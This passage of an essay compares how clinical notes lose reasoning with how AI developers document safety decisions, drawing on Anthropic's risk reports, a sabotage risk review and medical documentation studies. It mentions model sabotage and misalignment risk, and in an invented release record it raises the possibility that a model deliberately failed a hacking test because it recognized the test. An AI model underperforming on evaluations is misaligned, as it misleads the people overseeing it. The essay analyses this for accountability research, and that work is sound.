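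Group authorship could make safety records more or less candid. A doctor who leaves out a doubt may be the only person who knows about it, while several members of a safety team would know. But a text that everyone must approve tends to keep only what everyone accepts. The outcome probably depends on whether people who disagree have somewhere to say so. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) signed the main text of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Two other Anthropic employees wrote a separate internal review, which the company published with the report. These reviewers could criticize the argument without first getting the main text changed. Anthropic also published an outside assessment, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had seen both redacted and unredacted drafts.

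The clearest reason to doubt the medical analogy is that an AI test can leave behind the prompts, the model's answers and the scores. When an emergency doctor writes that a patient's ears were normal, nothing remains to show whether anyone looked. Because test data can be saved, Rep. Casar's office could ask in its second letter which models and dates were covered by the 141,006 test runs Anthropic had reviewed, and what the models' reasoning traces showed. A developer that fabricated results would be much more likely to be caught than a doctor who ticked an extra box. But test data cannot show why people found a result acceptable. In the invented release record, the logs would contain the score of 52% but not the reason for treating the 60% line as crossed.

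Audits could discourage defensive writing or encourage it. Illinois will require them from 2028. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has an oversight role at the company, can already demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not asked for one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An auditor who reads the private version can notice that a doubt has been left out, as METR did. But if auditors only check that each promised item is present, the company has a reason to write for the checklist. Danish family doctors blamed government quality appraisal for that sort of writing.

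Together, these differences remove much of what made clinical notes long. They do less to prevent omission, because a written doubt can still hurt the company in court and a written explanation can still help its rivals. The medical evidence is strong for dilution but weak for omission, so doctors' experience gives the least guidance about the loss that AI safety records are most likely to suffer. That experience is a good reason to check those records for missing reasoning, but a poor basis for confidently predicting that it will be missing.

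### Predictions that could fail

If the argument is right, successive records from the same developer should change in ways that researchers can look for.

| Prediction | How to measure it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More repeated text | Share of words that match the previous report in the same order | The share stays level or falls |
| Fewer rejected options and dissents | Number of each that the report explains | The numbers hold up as legal pressure grows |
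| More hedging | Expressed confidence in the public version, compared with the private one | The two versions match |
| More decisions made orally | Reasons that people give in testimony or interviews but that appear in no document | The documents already contain those reasons |

Anthropic's risk reports allow a rough check on repetition. They suit the purpose better than system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, because a risk report has to argue for a conclusion. The contents pages of the February 2026 report by Anthropic run to page 102. The August report has 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The page counts give the growth and also a ceiling on the redundancy, which the August report would reach only if Anthropic had copied the whole February report into it:

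growth: 186 ÷ 102 ≈ 1.82

highest possible redundancy: 102 ÷ 186 ≈ 55%

So the report grew by about 82% in six months, which means at least 45% of it must be new and at most 55% can be repeated. That maximum is below the 58.8% median for Portland office notes in 2018, and the true figure is probably much lower, since Mowshowitz found almost all of the material meaningfully new. The calculation assumes that both reports have about as many words per page and that the February report ends close to page 102. One pair of reports cannot show a trend, but this pair does not support the prediction that repetition will grow.

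The extra length does not show bloat either, because by August Anthropic had to explain an unreleased model stronger than its best public one, new security incidents and two rewritten thresholds. System cards may likewise grow because developers run more tests. Researchers could allow for this by comparing the number of test results with the number of words interpreting them. If the number of results doubles and the interpretation stays the same length, there is less reasoning per result, even if nobody copied any text.

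The 2025 pilot report is a useful baseline for tracking dissent because it came with a signed internal review. A later report without one would be a small sign that dissent is disappearing from the record. Claude's review of the August assessment would not replace a signed internal review, because a model that reads the finished argument cannot report what a worried employee said in a meeting. Researchers should also check whether a developer explains changes to its own standards. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Such a change can alter the verdict on a model that is itself unchanged, so readers need to know why the company changed the wording and what alternatives it considered.

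Hedging is harder to interpret. In the August report, Anthropic calls undetected severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", based on four arguments that each support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on their own. Readers can use these gradations to judge how strong each argument is, and defensive hedging would obscure them. The sentence about research speed had the opposite problem, because the public version was more definite than the private one. Sonographers hedge because they fear blame for missing something, but a company may also fear alarming its customers and investors. Counting cautious words would therefore miss some defensive writing, and only someone who can read both versions can measure how much they differ.

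Decisions made orally leave the least evidence, but the FTC may supply some. Its demands cover documents and testimony, so investigators will be able to compare what executives say about a decision with what the company wrote at the time. That comparison resembles the studies that compared clinical notes with recordings, except that executives will be speaking from memory, with lawyers beside them.

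Anthropic's next risk report, due by February 2027, will be its first since the subpoenas. If it contains fewer doubts and rejected options than the August report, legal pressure could explain the change, but so could the share sale or the newly crossed acceleration threshold. A developer that has received no subpoena would make a useful comparison. Researchers may need to collect its reports soon, because the FTC has said it will send demands to more organizations.

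## Documentation practices that kept clinical reasoning in the record

Hospitals have tried several ways to fix their notes, and an AI developer could adapt most of them to records of safety decisions. Researchers have usually measured whether the notes became shorter or more complete, because they can check that with software or a checklist. Far fewer have studied whether a later reader could see why the doctor chose one option over another.

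### Leaner templates

If a template fills notes with data nobody needs, a hospital can replace it with one that imports less. In *A Prescription for Note Bloat*, Kahn, Stewart and colleagues (2018) tested such a template at three University of California hospitals and one in Iowa. With it, interns had to type the physical examination themselves and complete a partly written sentence about which of the day's laboratory results were pertinent. After a lecture on documentation, interns could choose whether to use the template. Faculty graded 200 notes from late 2013 and 199 from the following spring.

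At the three hospitals that counted lines, the average note shrank from 361 lines to 265. Two other measures are more closely related to reasoning. The rating for synthesis, or pulling the facts together, rose from 3.6 to 3.9 out of 5. The share of notes that recorded whether the patient was improving, worsening or staying the same rose from 35% to 46%.

The second result is more convincing than the first. All nine quality ratings, including accuracy, rose by 0.3 or 0.4 points, so the graders may just have liked the new notes better overall. The graders belonged to the study team, knew which notes came later and agreed poorly with one another. They had less room to be generous when judging whether a note said the patient was improving. Still, more than half of the later notes did not say so, and the interns had gained several months of experience by then.

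Ratings improved on all nine qualities at the two hospitals whose staff had designed the template, but on none in Iowa, where interns used it for 79% of their notes. Copying from other doctors' notes did not fall significantly at the four hospitals combined. About four years later, one of the researchers, Neveen El-Farra, said that only some residents still used the template, according to Health Data Management's *Best practices, template improve EHR documentation quality*.

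*Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* (Feldman, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) describes a template used on three campuses of NYU Langone Health in New York that imports almost no data into the note. Links in each section open the patient's data in a panel beside the note, so the doctor can look at the results while typing only the ones that matter. The links disappear when the doctor publishes the note. Feldman and colleagues argue that when data flow into a note before the doctor has thought about the patient, the doctor can skip deciding what the data mean.

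Notes written with the new templates were about 40% shorter on average than notes from before the change. Daily progress notes fell from about 6,200 characters to 3,400. Doctors used the templates for 67% of their notes in the first three months, and those who chose them may have preferred short notes anyway. Nobody assessed the quality of the notes, so the study can't show whether the shorter notes left out only padding or some explanation too.

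An AI developer could do the same by writing a short argument and linking each claim to the full test results. It would have to keep a fixed copy of those results, because if someone reran a test, later readers could find a different score from the one the decision-makers saw. Outsiders often could not open the links because the evidence is secret. Authors who want to leave out a doubt could also use the short format as a respectable excuse. AI safety records are more likely to omit too much than to be padded, so a lean template would mainly address the smaller problem.

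### Prompts for reasoning

A hospital can ask for the text it wants instead of removing text. In February 2023, emergency doctors at a county hospital in Dallas got a default template with fields for interpreting laboratory results, scans and heart tracings, for discussions with specialists, and for a free-text account of their decisions. Residents could use it or keep their own templates, and all attended lectures on documentation. Smith, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Free-Form to Framework*, compared 257 charts from spring 2022 with 384 from spring 2024, checking each for 18 items.

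| Item in the chart | 2022 | 2024, template users | 2024, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreted any laboratory result | 31.5% | 63.6% | 47.1% |
| Interpreted a heart tracing | 16.7% | 29.7% | 16.4% |
| Discussed the patient's other conditions | 63.0% | 65.6% | 77.8% |
| Listed a differential diagnosis | 67.3% | 67.2% | 82.5% |
| Mentioned reviewing earlier records | 39.7% | 32.8% | 63.5% |

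Template users explained what test results meant, a small piece of reasoning, more often than non-users did. But they less often listed a differential diagnosis, where a reader would look for the possibilities the doctor had weighed. The template had no specific prompt for one, so residents may have filled in the fields they were given and felt they had finished.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the template did prompt for a review of earlier records, yet its users mentioned one only about half as often as non-users. Residents chose which template to use, and those who kept their own may have cared more about their notes or may already have had a line for the differential diagnosis. Template users did no worse on the differential diagnosis than residents had done in 2022, but they didn't share the non-users' improvement, which may have come from the lectures.

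The study's overall score is less useful than the separate items. In the abstract, the median rises from 5 points in 2022 to 7 among template users, but in the results section it rises from 7 to 9 for all the 2024 charts. The later groups differ, but both comparisons use the same 2022 charts, whose median cannot be both 5 and 7. Each chart also had only one reviewer, and the reviewers' medians ranged from 4 to 10, a wider gap than the 2-point improvement.

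A 1989 Canadian study found a similar trade-off. Doctors who used a 32-item form for neurological injuries recorded more about the time of the accident and the patient's medical history, but recorded the treatment plan less often. *Strategies for improving physician documentation in the emergency department* (Lorenzetti, Quan and colleagues, 2018) reviewed this study and 18 others. Nine of the 19 had mixed results. The only randomized one did not measure reasoning, but found that a commercial template raised the average bill from about $108 to $137.

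In *Exploring the Impact of Standardized, Condition-Specific Note Templates on Quality Metrics*, Breithaupt, Mohan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned templates for particular conditions to 23 neurology residents in San Francisco. Residents recorded whether the patient was driving in 92% of notes with the epilepsy template and 53% without it. They recorded advice about habits that make headaches worse in 77% of notes with the headache template and 21% without it. Most other items were similar, and the templates saved no time. The researchers analyzed only notes in which residents had followed their assignment, which weakens the protection randomization gives. The large differences still suggest that a prompt can get a doctor to record a specific fact, but the researchers did not test whether it could get a doctor to explain a choice.

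A safety decision record could include prompts for which options the company rejected, who disagreed, and what result would have stopped the release. A field labeled "Who disagreed?" has an advantage over a general instruction to be candid, because an author who wanted to hide an objection would have to write "nobody". That would be a false statement, which California's law covers more clearly than an omission.

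Authors might still answer only the listed questions, as some of the Dallas residents may have done. Adding one open question, such as what came closest to changing the decision, would work better than adding more fields, because no list can anticipate every consideration. The company would also have to stop staff from letting a language model fill in the fields, since it could produce a plausible rejected option for any decision, even one nobody had discussed.

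### Teaching and feedback

Teaching alone has a poor record of improving notes. In *Duly noted*, Fanucchi, Yan and Conigliaro (2016) ran an educational project with 38 residents at two sites, scored 116 of their notes on the same nine qualities that Kahn and colleagues used, and found no improvement. In *Improving Medical Student Surgery Notes Through Near-Peer Targeted Education*, students were taught how to organize notes but still often failed to document their reasoning, partly because they did not know enough surgery to explain the decisions.

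Programs that combine a template with regular audits have done better, but mostly at making notes complete. *Standardized Neonatal ICU Progress Note Template and Feedback System* (Butt, Varghese and colleagues, 2024) describes a newborn intensive care unit in the United Arab Emirates where compliance with seven requirements rose from 36% to 81% after the unit introduced a template, reminders and three-monthly reviews. The requirements included consistent information, no repetition and an up-to-date plan, but not the reasons behind the plan. *Evaluating Improvement in the Documentation of Patient Progress Notes* reports that none of the 226 notes in the first round of an audit had a complete plan. Every section improved over the next two rounds, but the auditors were again measuring completeness. As *Electronic Health Records as an Educational Tool* points out, trainees can fill in every part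 of a SOAP note without recording the thinking behind the assessment and plan.

A reasoning rubric is a good basis for feedback. Revised-IDEA scores how well a note explains the leading diagnosis and the alternatives, so a teacher can use it to tell a resident exactly which explanation is missing. Schaye and colleagues report that feedback is difficult because teachers have different standards for good reasoning and little time. Their scoring software could help with both problems. But accurate scoring doesn't show that residents who receive the scores go on to explain more. They might also learn to add two facts about an alternative diagnosis because the rubric rewards it, even if they hadn't considered that diagnosis at the time.

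An AI developer could ask staff from another team to score draft records on whether they list rejected options and explain doubts. These reviewers would notice if a record gave no reasons. To notice that the reasons given were good but played no part in the decision, they would also need to know what happened when the company decided.

### Comparing notes with visits, then telling the doctor

*Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that compared clinicians' notes with recordings of their visits. Between 2017 and 2019, the program sent actors posing as patients to 59 primary care clinicians in New Jersey. The clinicians had agreed to this but did not know which patients were actors. The actors secretly recorded 217 visits. After two visits, each clinician got a report that separated tasks they had done and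 documented, done but not documented, and documented but not done. A physician then coached the clinician by phone, and two more actors visited.

After feedback, documentation of tasks absent from the recordings fell from 18% to 16%. Notes omitted tasks that clinicians had performed about as often as before. Care improved more than the notes did, with clinicians carrying out 56% of the expected tasks, up from 46%. The notes had no comparison group, so the fall of two percentage points may have had another cause. The tasks were things like screening for depression or offering proper help with quitting smoking, so the program tested whether notes became more accurate about what clinicians did, but not whether they explained the reasons better.

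The method could be adapted to test whether a record includes the reasons for a decision. A developer could have one employee raise a prepared objection at a release meeting without telling whoever writes the record, then check whether the record included the objection and the answer to it. The developer could also compare the record with a recording of the meeting, without staging an objection.

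Lawyers would probably resist the recording because an investigator could demand it, and people who know they are being recorded may voice their doubts only in private. Planted objections would also waste the time of people making a serious decision, and might lead them to dismiss a real objection as a test. People also need repeated practice to benefit from feedback. The New Jersey clinicians had two more actors to practice on, while a developer might wait months for its next major release, so it could start with smaller and more frequent decisions, such as whether to give more employees access to an unreleased model.

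### Putting the assessment first

Some hospitals reorder the SOAP note so that the assessment and plan come before the history and measurements. This format is called APSO.

*Challenges and Opportunities to Improve the Clinician Experience Reviewing Electronic Progress Notes* (2019) compared note formats by having 23 residents read four patients' records of nine notes each. The residents took about a minute less per patient when the assessment came first than when the notes were in SOAP order. They were slowest, by nearly two minutes, when the order varied from note to note. A consistent order may therefore matter at least as much as which order a hospital chooses. The residents rated SOAP as the least demanding format, perhaps because they were used to it. The researchers timed the residents' spoken summaries of each case but did not report whether the summaries were right.

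In *Dynamic Electronic Health Record Note Prototype* (2017), Belden, Koopman and colleagues had sixteen physicians search for information in a SOAP note and in three new designs that put the assessment first. The physicians answered more accurately with two of the three new designs, but they were no faster at finding what was in the assessment and plan. The new designs also used columns or collapsed less important sections, so the order may not explain the improved accuracy.

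Sieja and colleagues (2017), in *Successful Implementation of APSO Notes Across a Major Health System*, surveyed clinicians in Colorado, where most notes already used the APSO format. Of those who replied, 67.7% found clinical reasoning easier to follow in it, but only 18% replied, and nobody checked whether the notes contained more reasoning than before. Putting the assessment first helps readers find whatever the doctor wrote there, but it adds no reasoning to a note that reads "Cough. Stop lisinopril, start losartan." Sieja and colleagues also mention a suspicion that APSO notes could fill up with more imported data, because the data no longer get in the reader's way.

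A safety decision record in this style would open with the decision, the reasons that settled it and the strongest objection, with the test results further down. This would take little extra work, and using the same order in every report would help outsiders compare releases. But the first page is the part investors, journalists and lawyers are most likely to read, so a company has most reason to polish it. If a company moved its summary to the front but wrote it the same way as before, omissions like the one in Anthropic's public August report could become harder to notice, since fewer people would read on.

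### Writing soon after the decision

Weed objected to notes written up on a Sunday morning because people who write late can adjust the story, but researchers have mostly studied how the timing of notes affects readers.

Payne, Keller and colleagues (2021) examined 4,938 notes from two Seattle hospitals in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*. Doctors signed 29% of the notes after 4 p.m., and nobody else could see a note until its author signed it. In a sample of 250, notes signed before noon had more readers than notes signed later, although nurses read late notes as often as early ones. If a doctor signs a note in the evening, a specialist who needed its reasoning that afternoon may get it too late.

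Notes written promptly can still contain outdated reasoning. Payne and colleagues describe a note that listed an MRI scan as planned even though it already contained the scan's result, because someone had copied the plan from the day before. Faster writing doesn't necessarily produce better notes either. *Using voice to create inpatient progress notes* reports a trial of dictation in which 100 notes from the dictation group and 100 from the control group did not differ significantly in overall quality or in synthesis. None of these researchers compared the reasons doctors gave promptly with the reasons they gave later for the same decision, which would be the direct test.

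Safety teams could improve on doctors' practice by writing before a decision as well as after it. Each person at a release meeting could write down their view and main reason beforehand, and the company could lock the finished record before releasing the model. The locked record could not reflect how the release turned out, and the separate views written beforehand would show who had changed their mind.

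Deadlines could defeat a rule that justifications be written promptly and then locked. If everyone expects a release to go ahead, staff will draft the justification weeks earlier, and the record will be prompt but won't describe any deliberation. If an executive then changes the release conditions on the last evening, the locked document will explain a different decision from the one made. The company would have to let the executive add a dated explanation, however brief.

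### Corrections that leave the original visible

A prompt record will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the woman with the cough mentions at her next visit that she used to smoke. The doctor could go back and change "never smoked" to "former smoker", which would make the record accurate about her but misleading about the doctor, who would seem to have known about the smoking and put off the X-ray anyway. A dated correction avoids this:

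> Added four weeks after the visit: I wrote that she had never smoked. She told me today that she smoked until 2009. If I had known, I would have ordered the X-ray at the first visit.

Visible corrections let a reader see what the doctor believed when deciding and how much the mistake mattered. The evidence for this practice comes from lawsuits rather than experiments, such as the $3 million settlement over an entry added after a patient's death. That case is a strong reason not to pass off a late entry as an original one, but it doesn't show that visible corrections preserve reasoning. They may even discourage doctors from correcting anything, if they fear that a lawyer will use the log of changes against them.

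AI developers need dated corrections even more, because people find new ways to use a model after its release, and safeguards that worked in tests can fail. A developer could publish each correction beside the original claim and state whether the new fact would have changed the decision. But every correction is a public admission, so the company might prefer to mention the problem only in its report on the next model. Readers of the first report would then not learn that part of its argument had failed. A rule that set a deadline for corrections would help, especially if the company did not first have to decide whether it was at fault.

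### A statement of what the decision-maker understands

All these practices concern what people write about the decision. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that decision-makers also write about their own understanding. They worry that a safety document no longer proves that anyone understands it, because companies are working faster and AI can produce a coherent argument that nobody has thought through.

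Under this proposal, the person who approves a release would prepare a Personal Understanding Statement, whose main claim is that they understand enough to make the decision. It covers the safety argument, the system and where people will use it, the decision and its consequences, and why the company considered this decision rather than an alternative. For each part, the person says whether they could explain and defend it themselves or are relying on someone else. If they are relying on someone else, they also say why that trust is justified.

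The statement includes a list of what the person does not understand. For each item, the person records how well they understand it and whether their decision depends on it. An executive may not know how a test works internally, but that gap is harmless if they need only the result. If the decision depends on an assumption that the executive only half understands, the executive has to learn more, give a good reason for trusting someone else's judgment, or not decide.

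The person also records any unease about the argument. Barrett and colleagues treat unease as a reason to look for awkward facts or dissenting opinions that somebody has played down or left out. If the search settles the unease, the person notes that in the statement. Otherwise, it becomes an objection that the safety argument has to address. With this practice, an executive who shared the virologist's discomfort in the earlier invented record could record it even without a test result to support it.

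Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company's decision about whether to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found they could set out the required parts, and doing so led them to change both the safety argument and the decision. They also designed tests of understanding, such as having the decision-maker defend the argument without help from AI, or respond to a plausible but flawed argument written by AI. They have not tried these tests on anyone, so a good statement might still come from someone who has a capable AI assistant but does not understand the decision.

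The list of gaps is the part companies are least likely to fill in candidly. After an accident, a lawyer could read to a jury what the chief executive had admitted not understanding. The company's own lawyers might therefore advise marking every gap as unimportant, and the statement would then become another form meant to show that the company took the danger seriously, as Lundahl argues happened with suicide risk assessments. Companies might be more candid if only a regulator or auditor read the list, though the public would then have to trust that reader.

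An executive could also understand a decision without being honest about the reasons for it. They could pass every test that Barrett and colleagues propose and still approve the release because a competitor was about to launch. The question about alternatives might reveal this, but the record should also include a direct question about what settled the matter.

### One decision, recorded twice

Here are two records of the same invented decision, to release a coding agent that is good at finding security flaws. The first is defensive:

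> Before release, we evaluated the model's hacking ability in line with our safety framework. The model failed in all 20 attempts to break into a test network. We consulted an outside security firm and took its views into account. Our safeguards include identity checks and the ability to suspend accounts. No evaluation can rule out every risk, and we will continue to monitor use. The safety committee reviewed the evidence and recommended release.

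Nothing in the record is false, but its one hedge would fit any released model, and a reader would never guess that the security firm had wanted to wait. Shortening the record would not help, because it lacks the argument. The faithful version is more than twice as long. A company lawyer would probably want to cut its lines about the competitor and the stolen accounts, which are among the most useful to anyone judging the next release.

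> On March 9, the chief executive decided to release the model to paying customers on March 12, but not to free accounts, after the safety committee voted 4 to 1 in favor. The model never broke into the test network, but it reached the last step in 3 of 20 attempts, and we assume that a skilled user could finish the job. We are relying on being able to identify paying customers and cut off a misused account within an hour. We would have waited five weeks for a second round of tests, but a competitor will probably release a similar agent this month. We rejected a filter that blocked all security work because it also stopped customers from fixing their own flaws. The outside firm and one committee member wanted the second round because they expect criminals to use stolen accounts, which would get around our identity checks. We think they are right about some cases and have no good answer. We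 don't know whether the model stopped at the last step because it lacked the skill or because it recognized the test, so we are not counting the failed attempts as evidence of safety. The one-hour figure comes from weekday drills, and the chief executive doubts that it will hold on a weekend. We would reverse the decision if someone used the model in a confirmed break-in or if the typical cutoff time rose above four hours. Correction, April 2 (original text unchanged): We wrote that we could cut off a misused account within an hour, but in the first three weeks the typical time was six hours. We withdrew the model today.

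## Confidential review and open notes: how the expected reader changes what is written

A lawyer who wanted to cut the competitor and the stolen accounts from the coding agent's record would be worried about who might read those lines, and better templates and earlier deadlines would not change that. In medicine, lawmakers and hospitals have tried two opposite remedies. They have kept some discussions of errors out of court, hoping doctors would speak frankly, and have opened ordinary notes to patients.

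### Meetings about what went wrong

At a morbidity and mortality conference, doctors present a patient's death or complication to colleagues for discussion. *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, a review of these meetings, traces them to surgical departments in the early 1900s. The body that accredits US residency programs has required the conferences since 1983.

Doctors' frank discussion of a colleague's mistake would be very useful to the patient's lawyer. Many states therefore give peer review a privilege, a legal right to keep material out of a lawsuit. Congress did not include a privilege in its earlier law on peer review, and some courts concluded that it had rejected one, according to The Federal Lawyer (2013). So a doctor could not be sure that peer review minutes protected in state court would also be protected in federal court.

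Even a reliable privilege doesn't protect a doctor from colleagues' blame at a review meeting. *The Impact of Anonymity in Emergency Medicine Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* says that these meetings have often reinforced a culture of "blame and shame", which makes trainees less likely to report errors. According to *An innovative resident-driven mortality case review curriculum*, many errors never come up, and the discussions rarely lead a hospital to change how it works.

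### What the 2005 act protects

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created a national privilege for error reports that hospitals choose to send to patient safety organizations. These outside bodies collect reports from several hospitals, look for causes and send back advice.

The act's text in the U.S. Code protects reports, analyses and statements that a hospital prepares for such an organization and sends to it. It also protects the organization's own work and the hospital's "deliberations or analysis" within its reporting system. Patients' lawyers cannot obtain this material or use it in court. A judge can release it for a criminal trial, but only after checking privately that it contains important evidence of a crime and that nobody can reasonably get that evidence elsewhere.

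The protection does not cover the patient's medical record, billing and discharge information, or any other original record. A hospital cannot make an existing document secret by sending a copy to the organization.

Whether many other documents are protected depends on why someone wrote them. The US health department's guidance, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), gives the example of a list of staff present at an accident. The list is unprotected if it comes from the routine schedule, but can be protected if the hospital compiles it only for the patient safety organization. A record that a health regulator requires is never protected, wherever the hospital stores it.

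Suppose the woman with the cough has her X-ray at four weeks, it shows a tumor, and the clinic looks into the delay:

| Material | Protected by the act? |
|---|---|
| The note from the first visit, including the reasons for putting off the X-ray | No |
| A report on the delay that state law requires | No |
| The doctor's account of what went wrong, written only for the patient safety organization and sent to it | Yes |
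| The organization's analysis of similar delays at other clinics | Yes |
| What a nurse saw and remembers | No, she can testify about it |

So the patient's lawyer can read the doctor's original reasons but not the doctor's later opinion of them. The act doesn't make the original note safer to write. It may even encourage doctors to be frank only in the protected papers, which the next doctor to treat the woman will not see.

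### Whether protection produces candor

Hospitals that use the system say they value the protection. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) surveyed a random sample of hospitals for *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), and 474 replied. An estimated 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and 83% of those called the legal protections a very important reason for doing so. One organization said its members were reluctant to submit reports of harm, but "they will talk in a protected environment". If so, protection may encourage conversation more than written reporting.

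These are the opinions of people who chose to take part. A better test would compare what staff reported before and after they gained protection. The inspector general has figures from two periods, though it did not collect them for this purpose. Its reviewers searched patients' charts for harm caused by care, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded it. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), hospitals had missed 86% of the harm events in a 2012 report and 49% in a 2025 report on patients discharged in October 2018.

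Patient safety organizations began operating in 2008, so they may have contributed to the improvement, but so may better software and growing attention to patient safety. The hospitals' explanations for what they still missed have little to do with lawsuits. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that staff did not consider the event harm in 46% of the missed cases, and that recording it was not standard practice in 18%. Staff might not admit fear to a government inspector, but a privilege would not help a hospital that defines harm too narrowly.

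In November 2004, Florida voters passed Amendment 7 to the state constitution, which gave patients access to previously confidential records about harmful incidents, including peer review and the analyses that hospitals make after an accident. In 2008 the state's supreme court ruled that the amendment also covered incidents from before the vote, according to *The Wake of Amendment 7* (2009) by the law firm Cole, Scott & Kissane. If confidentiality makes staff more candid, they should have reported less after losing it.

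Risk managers said this happened at once across the state, according to ATrain Education's *Preventing Medical Errors*, a training course that relays a 2005 commentary. But they worked for the institutions that the amendment exposed, and the course gives their impression, not a count of reports. Even a count would not isolate the effect of losing privilege, because voters passed another amendment that day that, according to the course, also discouraged reports. In the 2019 survey, after courts had challenged the federal protection in Florida, a patient safety organization said that some hospitals there were withholding information because they were unsure it would stay confidential.

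Evidence from other countries is also thin. In South Korea, annual safety reports rose from an average of about 7,500 to about 10,000. *Combination Relationship between Features of Person-Centered Care and Patient Safety Activities* credits the rise partly to a patient safety law, but both figures come from after the law, so they are not a before-and-after comparison.

In England, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* compared hospitals' reporting rates with what their staff said in a survey. Hospitals that kept reports confidential did receive more of them, but the correlation was only 0.17. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that it accounts for:

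confidentiality: 0.17² ≈ 3%

encouragement to report: 0.26² ≈ 7%

Keeping staff informed about incidents (0.23) and telling them what had changed as a result (0.20) also had slightly stronger correlations than confidentiality. The survey asked about confidentiality inside the hospital, not protection in court. Still, how managers respond to reports may matter at least as much as whether the reports are confidential.

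Protecting reviews from disclosure probably makes some people more willing to discuss errors. Nobody appears to have shown that it makes their written analysis more candid. Counting reports could not show this, because a hospital can file many reports that avoid mentioning awkward causes.

### What privilege can hide

Patients harmed by an error have the strongest claim to know its cause, and privilege can keep it from them. In the version of the cough visit where the doctor put off the X-ray only because the radiology department had closed, the note gives smoking history and a clear chest as the reasons. If the doctor admits the real reason only in a protected analysis, the clinic may extend the department's hours and spare other patients, but the woman will still have a false explanation in her chart. The act doesn't forbid the doctor to tell her the truth, and her lawyer could question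 the doctor under oath, but she or her lawyer would first have to suspect the explanation in the chart.

Some hospitals appear to have abused the protection. HHS reported that some providers kept legally required records only in the protected system and then refused to hand them over. Others seemed to put a copy there, destroy the original and claim that the copy was confidential. The department's guidance says that neither practice makes those records confidential.

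Privilege also makes the system hard to audit. Hospitals reported only five of 15 recorded cases of harm that they had to report to a federal infection tracking system or to their states. Two of the unreported cases contributed to patients' deaths. Because the law protects reports to patient safety organizations, the government's inspectors at HHS OIG could not include them in their figures or tell whether hospitals had reported the missing cases to those organizations instead.

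Ireland has tried to meet the objection by separating what hospitals must tell patients from what they may keep private. *Promoting quality improvement* describes a law, in force since September 2024, that requires hospitals to tell patients about certain incidents but protects clinical audits, in which staff review the quality of their own care. A patient there should at least hear that something went wrong. She still depends on the hospital's account of it, and the hospital might be required to tell her the reason for the delay or allowed to keep it private.

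### What clinicians changed when patients could read their notes

Open notes work the other way, by adding a reader. Most of the evidence on candor comes from surveys that *Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?* brings together:

| Clinicians | What they said they had changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US primary care doctors | How they record differential diagnoses | 26% |
| US mental health clinicians | Wrote fewer details | 69% |
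| Swedish mental health clinicians | Wrote less candidly | 22% |
| Swedish oncologists | Wrote less candidly | 67% |

About half of the primary care doctors had dropped terms such as "non-compliant" or changed how they recorded sensitive information. The next doctor loses nothing useful when an insult is dropped, but might when a differential diagnosis is changed. A doctor could explain a possible tumor more carefully because the patient will read the note, or leave it out so that she doesn't worry, and either would count as a change in these surveys. The figure for oncologists is based on only 43 people who said they had become less candid.

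Meier-Diedrich, Blease and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care*, examined the notes as well as asking about them. They collected 876 notes on 97 patients at three German psychiatric clinics, some written before patients had access and some after. Raters scored each note for 16 kinds of language, from 1 (absent) to 3 (present). The average score for demeaning language fell from 1.60 to 1.21, and for stigmatizing language from 1.32 to 1.10. Contrary to what critics of open notes would predict, the score for language that allowed for uncertainty or more than one point of view rose from 1.13 to 1.34.

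The interviews were less reassuring. Five of the ten clinicians said they wrote down a hypothesis, such as suspected psychosis, only after discussing it with the patient. Three deliberately left things out, including a psychologist who omitted concerns that a crisis might be coming. Discussing a hypothesis first may be good for patients, who hear it from a person instead of finding it on a screen, but when the clinician isn't ready for that conversation, the suspicion stays out of the note.

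The researchers took the earlier notes from the clinics' internal system and the later ones from a separate patient portal. Clinicians still wrote an internal note, then either copied it to the portal or rewrote it for the patient. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the internal notes changed. It may mostly show how notes written for patients differ from notes written for colleagues. Clinicians could still have recorded a worry about a coming crisis in the internal note.

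The evidence on length comes from a much larger study of cancer doctors and nurse practitioners in Boston. Rahimian, Warner and colleagues (2021), in *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider's documentation change?*, compared notes from before and after November 2013, when the hospital opened them to patients. Progress notes grew from an average of 6,174 characters to 6,648, and the assessment and plan within them from 1,435 to 1,597:

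whole note: 6,648 ÷ 6,174 ≈ 1.08

assessment and plan: 1,597 ÷ 1,435 ≈ 1.11

The part that should contain the reasoning grew by 11%, faster than the note as a whole, and the notes became slightly easier to read. The study had no comparison group, so these changes may not mean that doctors explained more because patients were reading. Notes in Portland also grew, by 60% in nine years, or about 5% a year. The midpoints of Boston's two periods are a little over two years apart, so at Portland's pace Boston's notes would have grown by about 13% without any patient reading them.

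Initial notes and letters to other doctors did not grow. This seems to count against a general trend, but a progress note can carry over text from an earlier one, and a first note on a patient usually has nothing similar to copy. Rahimian and colleagues did not measure copying, so the roughly two extra sentences in the assessment and plan could be explanation written for the patient or text copied from an earlier plan.

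Across these studies, clinicians clearly changed their tone when what they wrote had a new reader. The effect on candor seems to vary with the specialty and with how painful the information is.

### Protected analysis and open facts at an AI company

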